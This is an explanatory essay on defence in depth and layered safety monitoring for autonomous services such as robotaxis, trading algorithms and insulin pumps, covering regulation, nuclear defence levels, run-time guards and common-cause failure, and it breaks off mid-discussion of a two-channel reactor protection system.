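# Defence in depth and layered safety monitoring for autonomous services in regulated industries

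## Autonomous services and the regulators who permit them

Defence in depth means layering several safeguards so that no single failure leads to serious harm. It is important for autonomous services, such as robotaxi fleets, trading algorithms that place their own orders on an exchange, and hospital insulin pumps that set their own doses. In these services, a machine chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, so protection has to come from sound design, automatic checks, people who supervise remotely, and regulators who can restrict or stop the service.

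### What makes a service autonomous

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe an autonomous system as a loop of four steps in which the system senses its surroundings, interprets the readings, decides what to do and acts. The action changes the surroundings, and the loop starts again when the system senses the change.

| Step | Robotaxi | Trading algorithm | Insulin pump |
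|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Camera and radar readings | Prices and orders on the exchange | Blood glucose reading |
| Understand | Where the lanes and other road users are | Where the price is heading, what the firm already holds | Whether glucose is rising or falling |
| Decide | Brake, steer or carry on | Buy, sell, cancel or wait | Raise, lower or suspend the dose |
| Act | Move the brakes and steering | Send the order | Deliver the insulin |

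Some older machines run this loop too. London's Docklands Light Railway has long operated without drivers, and McDermid and colleagues credit such systems with good safety records. But physical controls keep people off its tracks, and signals govern the other trains. A robotaxi has to work on streets that its sensors only partly cover, towards a goal that nobody has fully specified. For example, the instruction "Take the passenger to the station" leaves out much that a human driver fills in without thinking.

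Definitions of autonomy differ on how much a system must handle on its own. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, distinguishes autonomous systems, which can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated, from automated ones, which cannot. By this definition, a trading program that follows fixed rules is only automated, but it can still send thousands of bad orders before anyone notices. That is a reason to prefer, for safety purposes, the broader definition, which counts a system as autonomous if it acts without a person approving each action.

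Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The second condition excludes most of the automation now in private cars. The US Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) sets out the scale engineers use to grade driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions, but the driver must take over when those conditions end. Level 4 needs no human driver within its limits, and robotaxi services in Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix have used it. Nobody has deployed Level 5, which would have no such limits.

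### Who answers for what

The manufacturer designs and builds the system. The operating company provides the service and answers to the regulator, which sets the conditions and can change or withdraw them. The operator is a person who runs or supervises the system and decides whether to leave it in control. Examples include a remote assistant watching robotaxis on a screen, a trader with a stop button, and a nurse on the ward.

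The law can separate a manufacturer's duties from an operating company's, even when one firm is both. Under the UK Act, an "authorised self-driving entity" has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test for self-driving. A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The self-driving entity would be responsible for a software update that weakened the car's braking, while the licensed operator would be responsible for responding to a car stranded across a junction.

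That licensed operator would normally be a company. Statutes use the word "operator" loosely. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's rules for approving fully automated driving systems, uses it for both the entity that provides the service (the "transport service operator") and a person outside the vehicle (the "remote intervention operator"). That person may ask the car to pull over and stop, or confirm a manoeuvre the car proposes while stationary, but may not drive it. From here on, "operator" means a person and "operating company" means the firm.

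"Operator trust" can mean the trust that the people who run a system have in it, which affects whether they leave it switched on after a fault, or the trust that passengers, regulators and the public place in the company that runs it. Later sections examine both. In either sense, trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, and either can exist without the other. For example, a nurse may distrust a pump but use it because the ward has no other. Trustworthiness is distinct from both and refers to whether the system deserves the trust.

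### Faults, hazards and risk

The European Commission defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. A failure is the end of some intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. For example, a cracked connector in a car's radar unit is a fault, but a failure occurs only when the radar stops working, perhaps months later when a pothole opens the crack.

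A hazard is a source of harm, such as a dose of insulin about to be given to a patient whose blood sugar is already low. Hazards can exist without a fault, and the Commission's rules separate functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns harm that arises when nothing has broken. For example, a camera that is working properly can miss a pedestrian in fog. Such cases are more likely to go unnoticed with machine learning, because engineers train the system on examples and never directly define what it should do in each situation.

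Risk combines the likelihood of a failure with the severity of its consequences. Dstl also stresses exposure, meaning how many systems are in use and for how long. Suppose a failure happens once in every 10 million kilometres. Ten cars that each cover 50,000 kilometres a year will together have it about once in 20 years. A fleet of 2,000 such cars will have it about ten times a year, even though the cars are just as reliable. A good record from a small trial is therefore weak evidence of how safe a large service will be.

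Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. If they catch 99 of every 100 such failures, the fleet of 2,000 still has one uncaught failure every ten years. No design eliminates this risk, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. The European Commission uses a manually driven vehicle in comparable service as its benchmark. The UK Parliament chose "careful and competent human drivers", arguably a stricter standard, because ordinary traffic includes drivers who are drunk or asleep.

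### Limits of use and safe stops

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers meant the system to work, including places, speeds, weather and times of day. A robotaxi's domain might be the surface streets of a single city, in daylight, with no more than light rain. McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the system will always stay inside its domain, and they ask for a separate analysis of how it stays safe outside that domain when handing control to a person is impracticable.

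When the system cannot safely continue, it should move to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as standing on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. Definitions differ on how good that state must be. In January 2020, *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defined it as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June, the definition had become a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches "in order to reduce the risk of a crash", which is easier to satisfy. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) noted that the term can mean either the best state the driving system can reach given its own limits, or the state it should reach given only the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle. A car whose software can only stop in the fast lane would meet the first definition but fail the second if the shoulder was free.

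United Nations rule-makers prefer the term "mitigated risk condition". A working-group proposal listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, in its entry for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, does not fix the vehicle's final position, and its examples range from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. Outside transport, stopping may itself do harm. A trading algorithm that halts can leave its firm holding shares that are falling in price, and an insulin pump may need to fall back to a steady dose a clinician has set in advance.

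### Safety management systems and safety cases

A safety management system is the set of audited processes a company uses to find, reduce and track risk over a system's life. For example, a remote operator might report a near miss, an engineer might trace the cause, and the company might then check that the correction has reached every car. The driving rules that the UN adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to have such a system (UN News, 2026).

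A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the insulin pump, the main claim might be that it will not deliver a dangerous overdose to an adult on a hospital ward. Narrower claims about the accuracy of the glucose sensor, the limit on any single dose and the alarm would support it, each with its own test results. The argument is only as strong as its weakest claim. A company has an obvious interest in collecting favourable results, so Dstl advises developers to try to make the system misbehave. It warns that developers who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough.

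### Three routes to market

When a product needs approval before sale, a public authority or a body acting for it examines the product first. In the EU, a manufacturer submits a description of the driving system, its operational design domain, its safety concept and its test results, and the authority or its technical service assesses these against set specifications before the authority issues a certificate. The European Commission's rules, as adopted in 2022, covered automated parking and vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a predefined route. Prior approval lets an outsider examine the product before any passenger boards, but the authority has to judge a product whose software and surroundings will both change. Simon Smith, an engineer and fellow of a University of York programme on autonomous systems, argued in *Inside the Pyramid* (2022) that a verdict on autonomous systems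 generally is hard to reach at a single moment, and that regulators need ways to keep judging them.

Under self-certification with recall, a product goes on sale before the government checks it. In the United States, manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, a duty restated by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020). The agency does not approve vehicles before manufacture but can order or encourage a recall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. The American Automotive Policy Council, an industry body, considers the name "self-certification" misleading, since government authorities test vehicles already on sale and manufacturers must promptly report possible noncompliance. That is a fair correction, but the government's check still comes after the cars have reached the road. The standards also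 mostly assume a human driver, so a company could truthfully certify the brakes and lights without having shown anyone that its software drives well.

The third route is an operating permit, which applies to the company and its service. The UK Parliament gave ministers the power to license companies that run vehicles with no responsible person in charge on board. The licensing scheme must aim for licence holders with good repute, sound finances and proven competence. A regulator with this power over a company can act without showing that a product is defective. Under the same Act, a minister who only suspects that a vehicle has broken a requirement may suspend its authorisation until the enquiry ends. These provisions were still not in force when the law firm SHMA reviewed the Act a year after it passed.

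Countries combine these routes. The UK scheme combines vehicle approval with a licence for the company. In the United States, state rules vary, and a robotaxi company that self-certifies its cars to federal standards may still need a state's permission to carry passengers.

### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

Whatever the route, the regulator also has to choose between prescriptive rules, which specify what a company must build or do, and goal-based rules, which specify what it must achieve. Smith takes an example from a UK government paper, in which "do not exceed 70mph" is a prescriptive rule and "drive prudently" is a goal.

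Prescriptive rules suit products that engineers understand well. An inspector can take a car off the production line, measure its braking distance, and pass or fail it. Aircraft propellers have a known list of hazardous effects, and the maker can show that it has controlled each one. No comparable list exists for a self-driving system, and Smith doubts that anyone could write a pass-or-fail test for every safety-related aspect of its behaviour. Under a goal-based rule, the company argues that it has met the goal, usually in a safety case, and uses tests as one kind of evidence among several.

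The drawback is that somebody must judge the safety argument. Smith warns that ambiguity about what counts as safe enough gives companies room to lobby, and in the worst case to capture the regulator. He also wants regulators to know enough about machine learning to ask the right questions and challenge the answers. The UN has accepted this drawback. In March 2026 Japan's representative told the UN's vehicle-regulation forum that the draft driving rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a record on GlobalAutoRegs. The same technical requirements can work through self-certification or through approval before sale, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an account by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT.

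### A driverless car and a closed lane

A robotaxi is travelling on a freeway at night at 30 metres per second, about 108 kilometres an hour. It carries a passenger and no driver. Ahead, a road crew has closed the right-hand lane, which is the lane the car is in. Warning signs stand at the roadside, a line of cones slants across the lane, and people are working beyond the cones. Several things could stop the car from entering, roughly in this order:

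1. The operating company keeps the car away, either because its operational design domain excludes freeways or because a feed of planned roadworks sends it by another road.
2. The driving system detects the signs and cones, recognises a closed lane and moves over in good time.
3. A run-time monitor, a component that checks the system while it operates, finds that the planned path crosses the cones and triggers the brakes.
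4. The car finds no safe way forward and brings itself to a minimal risk condition short of the cones.
5. A remote operator receives an alert and tells the car to stop.
6. A barrier or a heavy truck at the head of the works blocks the way.
7. After an earlier incident, the company or the regulator has already taken the fleet off freeways. This does nothing for the crew in the first incident and protects the next one.

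How much each of these can do depends on distance. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from a speed of 30 metres per second needs 30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop. If it first recognises the cones at 150 metres, it has 60 metres, or two seconds, before it must start braking. An automatic monitor can act in that time, but a remote operator who must first look at the picture and understand it probably cannot, unless the car has already slowed down.

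The driving system's own attempt can go wrong at any step of the loop. Dirt on a lens may hide the cones. The cameras may pick up the cones while the software classes them as stray objects rather than the edge of a closure. Or the software may recognise the closure correctly and still plan to squeeze past a slow truck first. McDermid and colleagues analyse errors in the system's picture of the world separately from bad decisions it would make even with a perfect picture. The misclassified cones are hard for the other safeguards on the list to catch. Every component is working as built, so a self-test finds no fault, and a monitor that takes its picture of the road from the same software is not triggered.

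## Defence in depth: what counts as a layer

The safeguards at the closed lane include a route planner, a run-time monitor and a parked truck. Adding more safeguards would not necessarily make the road crew safer, because some only appear to protect and others stop working without anyone noticing. Nuclear engineers have a well-developed method for organizing such safeguards.

### Five levels from nuclear power

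Nuclear engineers took up defence in depth in the 1960s and early 1970s, beginning with physical barriers, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, a paper from the French utility EDF (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). In a water-cooled reactor, radioactive material has to escape the fuel, its cladding, the cooling circuit and the containment building to reach the public. Because an accident can damage these barriers, engineers added levels of protection to keep them intact. After the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they gave more attention to accidents worse than the designers had assumed.

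*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), a report by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes five levels of defence. If one level fails, the next comes into play.

| Level | Purpose in a nuclear plant | Main means | At the closed lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation | The company routes the car around the works, or the driving system sees the cones early and changes lane |
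| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and limiting systems, surveillance | The car detects dirt on a lens and slows down |
| 3 | Control accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | The monitor finds that the planned path crosses the cones, and the car brakes to a stop short of them |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Extra measures, accident management | The car runs through the cones, and a heavy truck stops it before it reaches the crew |
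| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant | Paramedics treat the injured and police close the road |

Taking the fleet off freeways after an incident belongs at Level 1, prevention, because the IAEA includes learning from operating experience at that level. The IAEA gives prevention priority over the other levels because equipment generally performs worse, and less predictably, once a plant has left its normal state. The same is true of the car. Changing lane 150 metres before the cones is an ordinary manoeuvre, but the outcome of an emergency stop on a freeway depends on the road surface and on whoever is driving behind.

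The comparison is weakest at Level 4. Most severe nuclear accidents develop slowly enough for staff to work out what has happened and restore cooling, perhaps with equipment intended for something else. The car has about two seconds before it must start braking, which is too short for anyone to improvise, so whatever protects the crew at Level 4 has to be in place before the car arrives.

Even the nuclear industry has no single agreed definition of defence in depth. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found that people had not always used the term consistently. However, the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), which deals with small modular reactors, still keeps all five levels. It adds that experience since 1996 calls for more independence between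 them and better ways to limit an accident once it has begun.

### Redundancy, diversity, margin and fail-safe design

Redundancy means having more of the same part than the job requires, such as two identical forward cameras. If one breaks, the other still works. The second camera does not help if both feed the same software and that software misclassifies cones as stray objects. Diversity means doing the same job in different ways, such as with a camera and a radar, so that a single flaw is less likely to defeat both.

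A safety margin is spare capacity, such as the 60 metres the car has to spare if it recognises the cones at 150 metres. Fail-safe design puts the system in a safe state when a part fails, as when a train's brakes engage after a loss of air pressure. This works only if a safe state exists, and stopping is not safe for a car in the fast lane or a trading algorithm in a falling market.

All of these can strengthen a single layer. The IAEA lists redundancy and diversity among the design principles for Level 3 equipment alone. Defence in depth concerns what happens after a layer fails, however strong it was. Two cameras, a radar and a generous margin all help the driving system respond to the closure. If it drives on, the crew needs separate protection, such as the monitor or the truck.

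Sometimes no further layer is feasible. The IAEA gives the example of a reactor's pressure vessel failing suddenly, and recommends precautions against this such as better materials, regular inspection and extra margin. A car's tyres present much the same problem, because the driving system, the monitor and the remote operator all rely on the tyres' grip to stop the car.

### The Swiss cheese model

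The best-known model of how layers fail is the Swiss cheese model, developed by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and the holes are its weaknesses, which open, close and move over time. Usually one slice blocks what gets through another, but an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, set out the idea behind the Swiss cheese model before it was linked to cheese. He drew a row of planes and described a "trajectory of opportunity" through a system's defences. He distinguished active failures, which do immediate harm and usually come from people at the controls, from latent failures, which lie dormant until something else exposes them. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff cause most latent failures.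 As evidence, Reason cited an industry analysis of 387 root causes behind 180 events reported by nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. By his reckoning, operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of those causes.

In the closed-lane example, the latent failures might be a cut in the lens-cleaning budget, a roadworks feed that nobody updates at weekends, and training data with few examples of slanting lines of cones. All three could cause no harm for months, until a crew closes a lane at short notice on a Saturday night.

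The model explains why an accident in a well-protected system usually takes several failures, but it gives little help in finding the holes beforehand. In 1990, Reason acknowledged that his comparison of latent failures to germs lying dormant in a body was "far from being a workable theory". He thought it would collapse if people could identify latent failures only after an accident.

One bad software update can open holes in several slices at once, but drawing the slices separately also suggests that the holes open independently. The picture leaves out timing too. A remote operator who takes up to ten seconds to spot the cones can't help a car that must brake within two, yet the picture would show that operator as a solid slice.

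### A test for a layer

A safeguard can therefore appear on a company's safety diagram without being able to stop anything. To count as a layer against a particular hazard, it should meet four conditions:

1. It receives a signal that the problem produces.
2. It recognises that signal as a problem.
3. It has the authority to act, which for a person may mean permission to halt the service and for a machine may mean control of the brakes.
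4. It acts in time to prevent or reduce the harm.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, supports these conditions for layers that depend on people. It describes human intervention as giving limited protection when detection comes too late or when operators lack information, time or authority.

The test applies to safeguards that must respond once something has gone wrong. Sound design at Level 1 keeps the problem from arising, so engineers must judge it by other evidence. A passive barrier passes the test easily. For the truck at the head of the works, the impact is the signal and the truck's weight provides the response.

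Suppose the car records every hard stop and an engineer reads the log the following week. The log contains the right signal, and the engineer may well understand it, but too late to protect the crew. A log read weekly could be a layer against a slower hazard, provided that the reader can act on it. If the glucose sensor in an insulin pump drifts over two months, the reader may catch the drift and withdraw the pump before the doses become dangerous.

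When nobody can respond to an alarm, the reason is usually that nobody present has the authority to act. For example, a trading firm's alarm might sound at 3 a.m. because an algorithm has passed its loss limit. The night clerk understands the alarm, but only the head trader may halt the algorithm, and she is asleep. A second alarm would not help. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes the same point about the barriers around nuclear sites, which detect or delay an intruder but need an accompanying response. Adding more such barriers provides redundancy, but redundancy alone is not defence in depth.

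A speed limit enforced in hardware is harder to classify. Suppose a device caps the car at 20 metres per second, whatever speed the software requests. The device is an excellent layer against excessive speed, since it measures the speed directly, has full authority over the motor and acts at once. It is not a layer against the closed lane, because it cannot detect cones, but it does give the other layers more margin. At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop instead of 90, so a driving system that first recognised the cones at 80 metres could still stop in time. The cap might also create a new hazard if the traffic behind is moving much faster.

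An insurance policy does not count as a layer against physical harm, because it pays out after the injury and neither prevents nor treats it. It may be a good layer against the operating company's bankruptcy. An insurer could also require a working monitor as a condition of cover, but then the monitor would be the layer, and the policy would give the company a reason to maintain it.

### Simple guards for learned components

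The driving system at the closed lane failed because of what it had learned, or had not learned, about cones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers should expect such failures and put simpler layers around the learned component. They call these layers guards, meaning run-time monitors that can overrule the component they check. Their argument runs as follows:

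1. Engineers can rely on a safety-critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely.
2. They cannot understand a component built by machine learning that well.
3. They can instead check, during operation, whether each action the component proposes is safe.
4. They can often build that check from conventional software, which they do understand.
5. If the check can override the component, the safety of the whole system rests on the check, and little depends on the learned part.

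Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing a component is not a practical substitute for understanding it. They use figures from aviation, where a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* is only about even. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or roughly 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would last more than a century. Engineers who already have good reason to believe that the system is free of faults can expect about 10*n* further hours without failure after the same test, but that reason has to come from understanding how the system works.

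Learned components offer little of this understanding. Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down why a particular combination should recognise a cone. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged that researchers had begun to link groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but considered this well short of what safety assurance requires.

Guards work well when the check is simple. For example, a drone may be safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, whatever the learned component decides.

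The closed lane is much harder, because a guard must locate the cones and people, which usually takes machine learning too. A guard that uses the driving system's detections inherits any mistakes in them. One that relies on basic radar and emergency braking avoids this but is crude. It would probably detect the truck at the head of the works, but it might miss a plastic cone and could brake hard for an empty cardboard box.

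Bloomfield and Rushby propose using several guards, as nuclear plants do. A plant has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe range, and a simpler, highly assured system that shuts it down. A car could similarly have a learned driving system, a second learned system dedicated to safety, and a conventional emergency brake. The second system would only have to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers and other drivers to tolerate, so nobody would need to prove that it was reliable.

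The opposing view is that effort should go into making the learned component trustworthy. Developers would specify what it must perceive, work out which errors could cause harm, collect training data that cover those cases and test the result rigorously. The main attraction is that better perception prevents the emergency. A car that recognises the closure at 150 metres can change lane smoothly, whereas a crude guard acts late and can cause a rear-end collision.

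Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is good practice but doubt that it is enough. Methods for guaranteeing that small changes in an image will not alter the software's output worked only on fairly simple systems, and a consistent output can still be wrong. They also cite the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never established her path. Developers now have better ways of combining sensor readings, but no established way of showing that these are good enough. A guard that checked only for a solid object in the car's way would not have needed to classify her.

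Much of this disagreement depends on whether a simple check can detect the hazard in question. A simple check can often detect a solid object ahead, which makes a strong case for a guard, but it probably cannot detect a lane closed by a line of cones, so the learned component has to be good as well. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that both approaches are necessary. An earlier report for Dstl by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) covers both, with separate safety-case templates for a monitor and for a learned sensor.

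### How layers hide each other's decay

Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, objected that when a system has several safeguards, someone can disable one without any visible effect. This objection applies to every kind of layer. A driver who brakes too late in city traffic finds out immediately and adjusts, but a technician who leaves a monitor disconnected after a repair gets no such warning, because the car drives exactly as it did before.

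A failed monitor can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the driving system misses one lane closure in 10,000 and each car passes two closures a day. If one car's monitor stops working, that car will run for an average of 5,000 days, nearly 14 years, before the driving system misses a closure that the monitor should have caught. If a software update disables the monitor on a fleet of 2,000 cars, the first such miss will come within two or three days on average, and the company may first learn of the failure when a car enters a closed lane.

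In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that commercial pressure makes this worse. His main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. People responsible for the ship's design, loading, timetable and crew had each made decisions that saved time or money. None of them could see the state of all the safeguards, and the safety of one person's shortcut depended on shortcuts others had taken. Rasmussen concluded that such accidents happen because the whole organisation drifts towards them, not through the coincidence of independent failures that a casual reading of the Swiss cheese model might suggest.

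A robotaxi company could drift in the same way. The maintenance department cleans the lenses less often because it expects the monitor to catch any mistakes. The software team makes the monitor less sensitive, to reduce false braking, because remote operators are watching. The operations manager then gives each remote operator more cars to watch because the monitor hardly ever raises an alert. Each decision is reasonable if the other safeguards are sound, but together the decisions weaken all three.

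Monitoring each layer separately would answer Rasmussen's objection, because a failure in one layer would be noticed while the others still worked. Nuclear practice already requires much of this. The IAEA calls for equipment that staff can test without seriously disrupting the plant, and for periodic tests and inspections of systems that matter for safety, including supporting ones such as power supplies. It also holds that having several safeguards does not justify running a plant with one of them missing. For the robotaxi, testing the monitor every morning would mean that it could go no more than a day, or two closures, without a failure being discovered. With an annual inspection, a failed monitor could go undiscovered for 730 closures, with about a 7 per cent chance that the driving system would miss at least one of them.

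The company should also record every time a later layer had to act. When the monitor brakes for a closure that the driving system missed, the driving system has failed, even though nobody was hurt. A record that counts only collisions would omit that failure.

Separate monitoring has limits. A self-test can confirm that the monitor is running and can apply the brakes, but not that it would recognise a slanting line of cones at night. To test that, engineers have to feed it recordings of real closures or drive it past cones on a test track. The checks also depend on people. McLeod (2016), in *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies*, observes that human performance is the most widely relied-on barrier in process industries such as chemicals, partly because people inspect and maintain the engineered barriers. Those people work under the pressures that Rasmussen described.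 A car whose monitor has failed will probably still drive well today, and it earns nothing in the depot, so someone who is not responsible for the day's revenue should have the authority to keep it there.

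## Independence: when layers fail together

A company can test every layer separately and still not know whether one event could defeat several at once. For example, when an autonomous vehicle approaches a lane closed off with cones, the driving system, the run-time monitor and the remote operator may all rely on the same camera. Dirt on its lens would then hide the cones from all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two or more layers fail for the same reason.

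### Calculating joint failure

Two layers are independent if the failure of one leaves the other's chance of failing unchanged. Layers in real systems rarely meet this condition. Whether they do or not, the chance that layers A, B and C all fail in the same situation is:

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A has failed) × P(C fails | A and B have failed)

Suppose a car has a driving system, a monitor and a remote operator who watches it, and the car is moving slowly enough for the operator to help. In tests, each of the three misses 1 lane closure in 100. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same closure 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 1,000,000 closures.

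But the closures that get past the driving system are unusual. Most are at night, with dirty cones in an odd pattern. Suppose the monitor misses 1 in 5 of these, and the operator misses half of those that get past both machines. The chance of joint failure is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each could still miss only 1 closure in 100 overall. The company has to test the monitor on the closures the driving system missed. At this miss rate, it would need recordings of about 10,000 closures to collect 100 missed ones.

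Engineers who lack such data often use the beta-factor model. It applies to channels, which are parallel sets of equipment that can each do the same safety job. The model divides a channel's failures into those that it has alone and those that it shares with the other channels. If each of two channels fails with probability *p*, and beta (β) is the shared fraction, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

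With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared failures contribute 0.0001 and the coincidences contribute 0.00000081. The total is about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 under independence. Halving the shared fraction would nearly halve the risk, but a third channel of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared failures would disable it too.

Beta is difficult to choose, and the choice is often a judgment based on experience with similar equipment. A single number also does not show the circumstances in which channels fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, raised this objection to an earlier model that used one correlation factor for software. They expected the chance of identical wrong outputs to vary between inputs, and doubted that one figure could represent that variation.

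### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification. The programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and the system acts on the majority answer. Advocates of the method assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

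Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of the same program, which was part of a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, and they used a different set for each version so that a common test would not filter out common faults. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and checked the results against another program, which had already been through several million tests.

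Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, there would have been only about 127 such cases if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher or classroom cannot explain the result.

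Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but other students checked for only one of these. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that also appeared in other programs.

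The experiment covered one task, and no program was much longer than 1,000 lines. Most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

Knight and Leveson did not claim that extra versions were useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) highlights a part of their work that critics of the method often leave out. When Knight and Leveson calculated how every possible group of three programs would perform by majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as the single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A regulator has to approve one particular system,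 so a good average provides only limited assurance.

### Why hard cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had already proposed an explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. They imagined all the programs that developers might write for a task. For any input *x*, the difficulty θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. Two programs written separately will both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the system will meet, this gives:

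P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the risk if the layers fail independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it cannot be negative. An engineer who assumes independence will therefore underestimate the risk unless every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 99 road closures in 100 are easy and every driving system recognises them. The remaining one is marked by a slanting line of cones at night, and half of all driving systems miss it. A driving system picked at random misses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of closures, or 1 in 200. If two such systems failed independently, both would miss 0.005² of closures, or 1 in 40,000. In fact, both miss 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. Even if the two development teams have had no contact, any closure that one system misses must be a hard one, so the other system has an even chance of missing it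 too.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways, for instance with different programming languages or test methods. Each method now has its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ for method A × mean of θ for method B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the pair fails together less often than independent programs would. Suppose a camera system misses half of the closures in low sun, a radar system misses half of those beside steel barriers, and each group makes up 1 per cent of closures. Each system then misses 1 closure in 200, but if the groups do not overlap, they never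 miss the same one.

This is a good reason to choose different methods deliberately instead of hoping that differences will arise by chance. But it does not justify assuming a negative covariance, and Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to support that assumption in a real application at the time. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

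Diversity also has drawbacks. If the second method produces much worse programs, a mixed pair can be less reliable than two programs made by the better method. Strict separation between teams can also hide mistakes. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and systems engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements. If the specification omits slanting lines of cones, two teams that follow it will both omit them.

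### A complex channel with a simple backup

When both channels of a system are complex, engineers cannot easily measure how much the channels' failures overlap. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to avoid this problem when one channel is complex and the other is so simple that it might have no faults.

Littlewood and Rushby use the example of Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in England where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might reasonably believe that it is "perfect", meaning that it contains no design fault that could ever stop it from working. Because the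 engineers cannot be certain of this, they assign it a probability.

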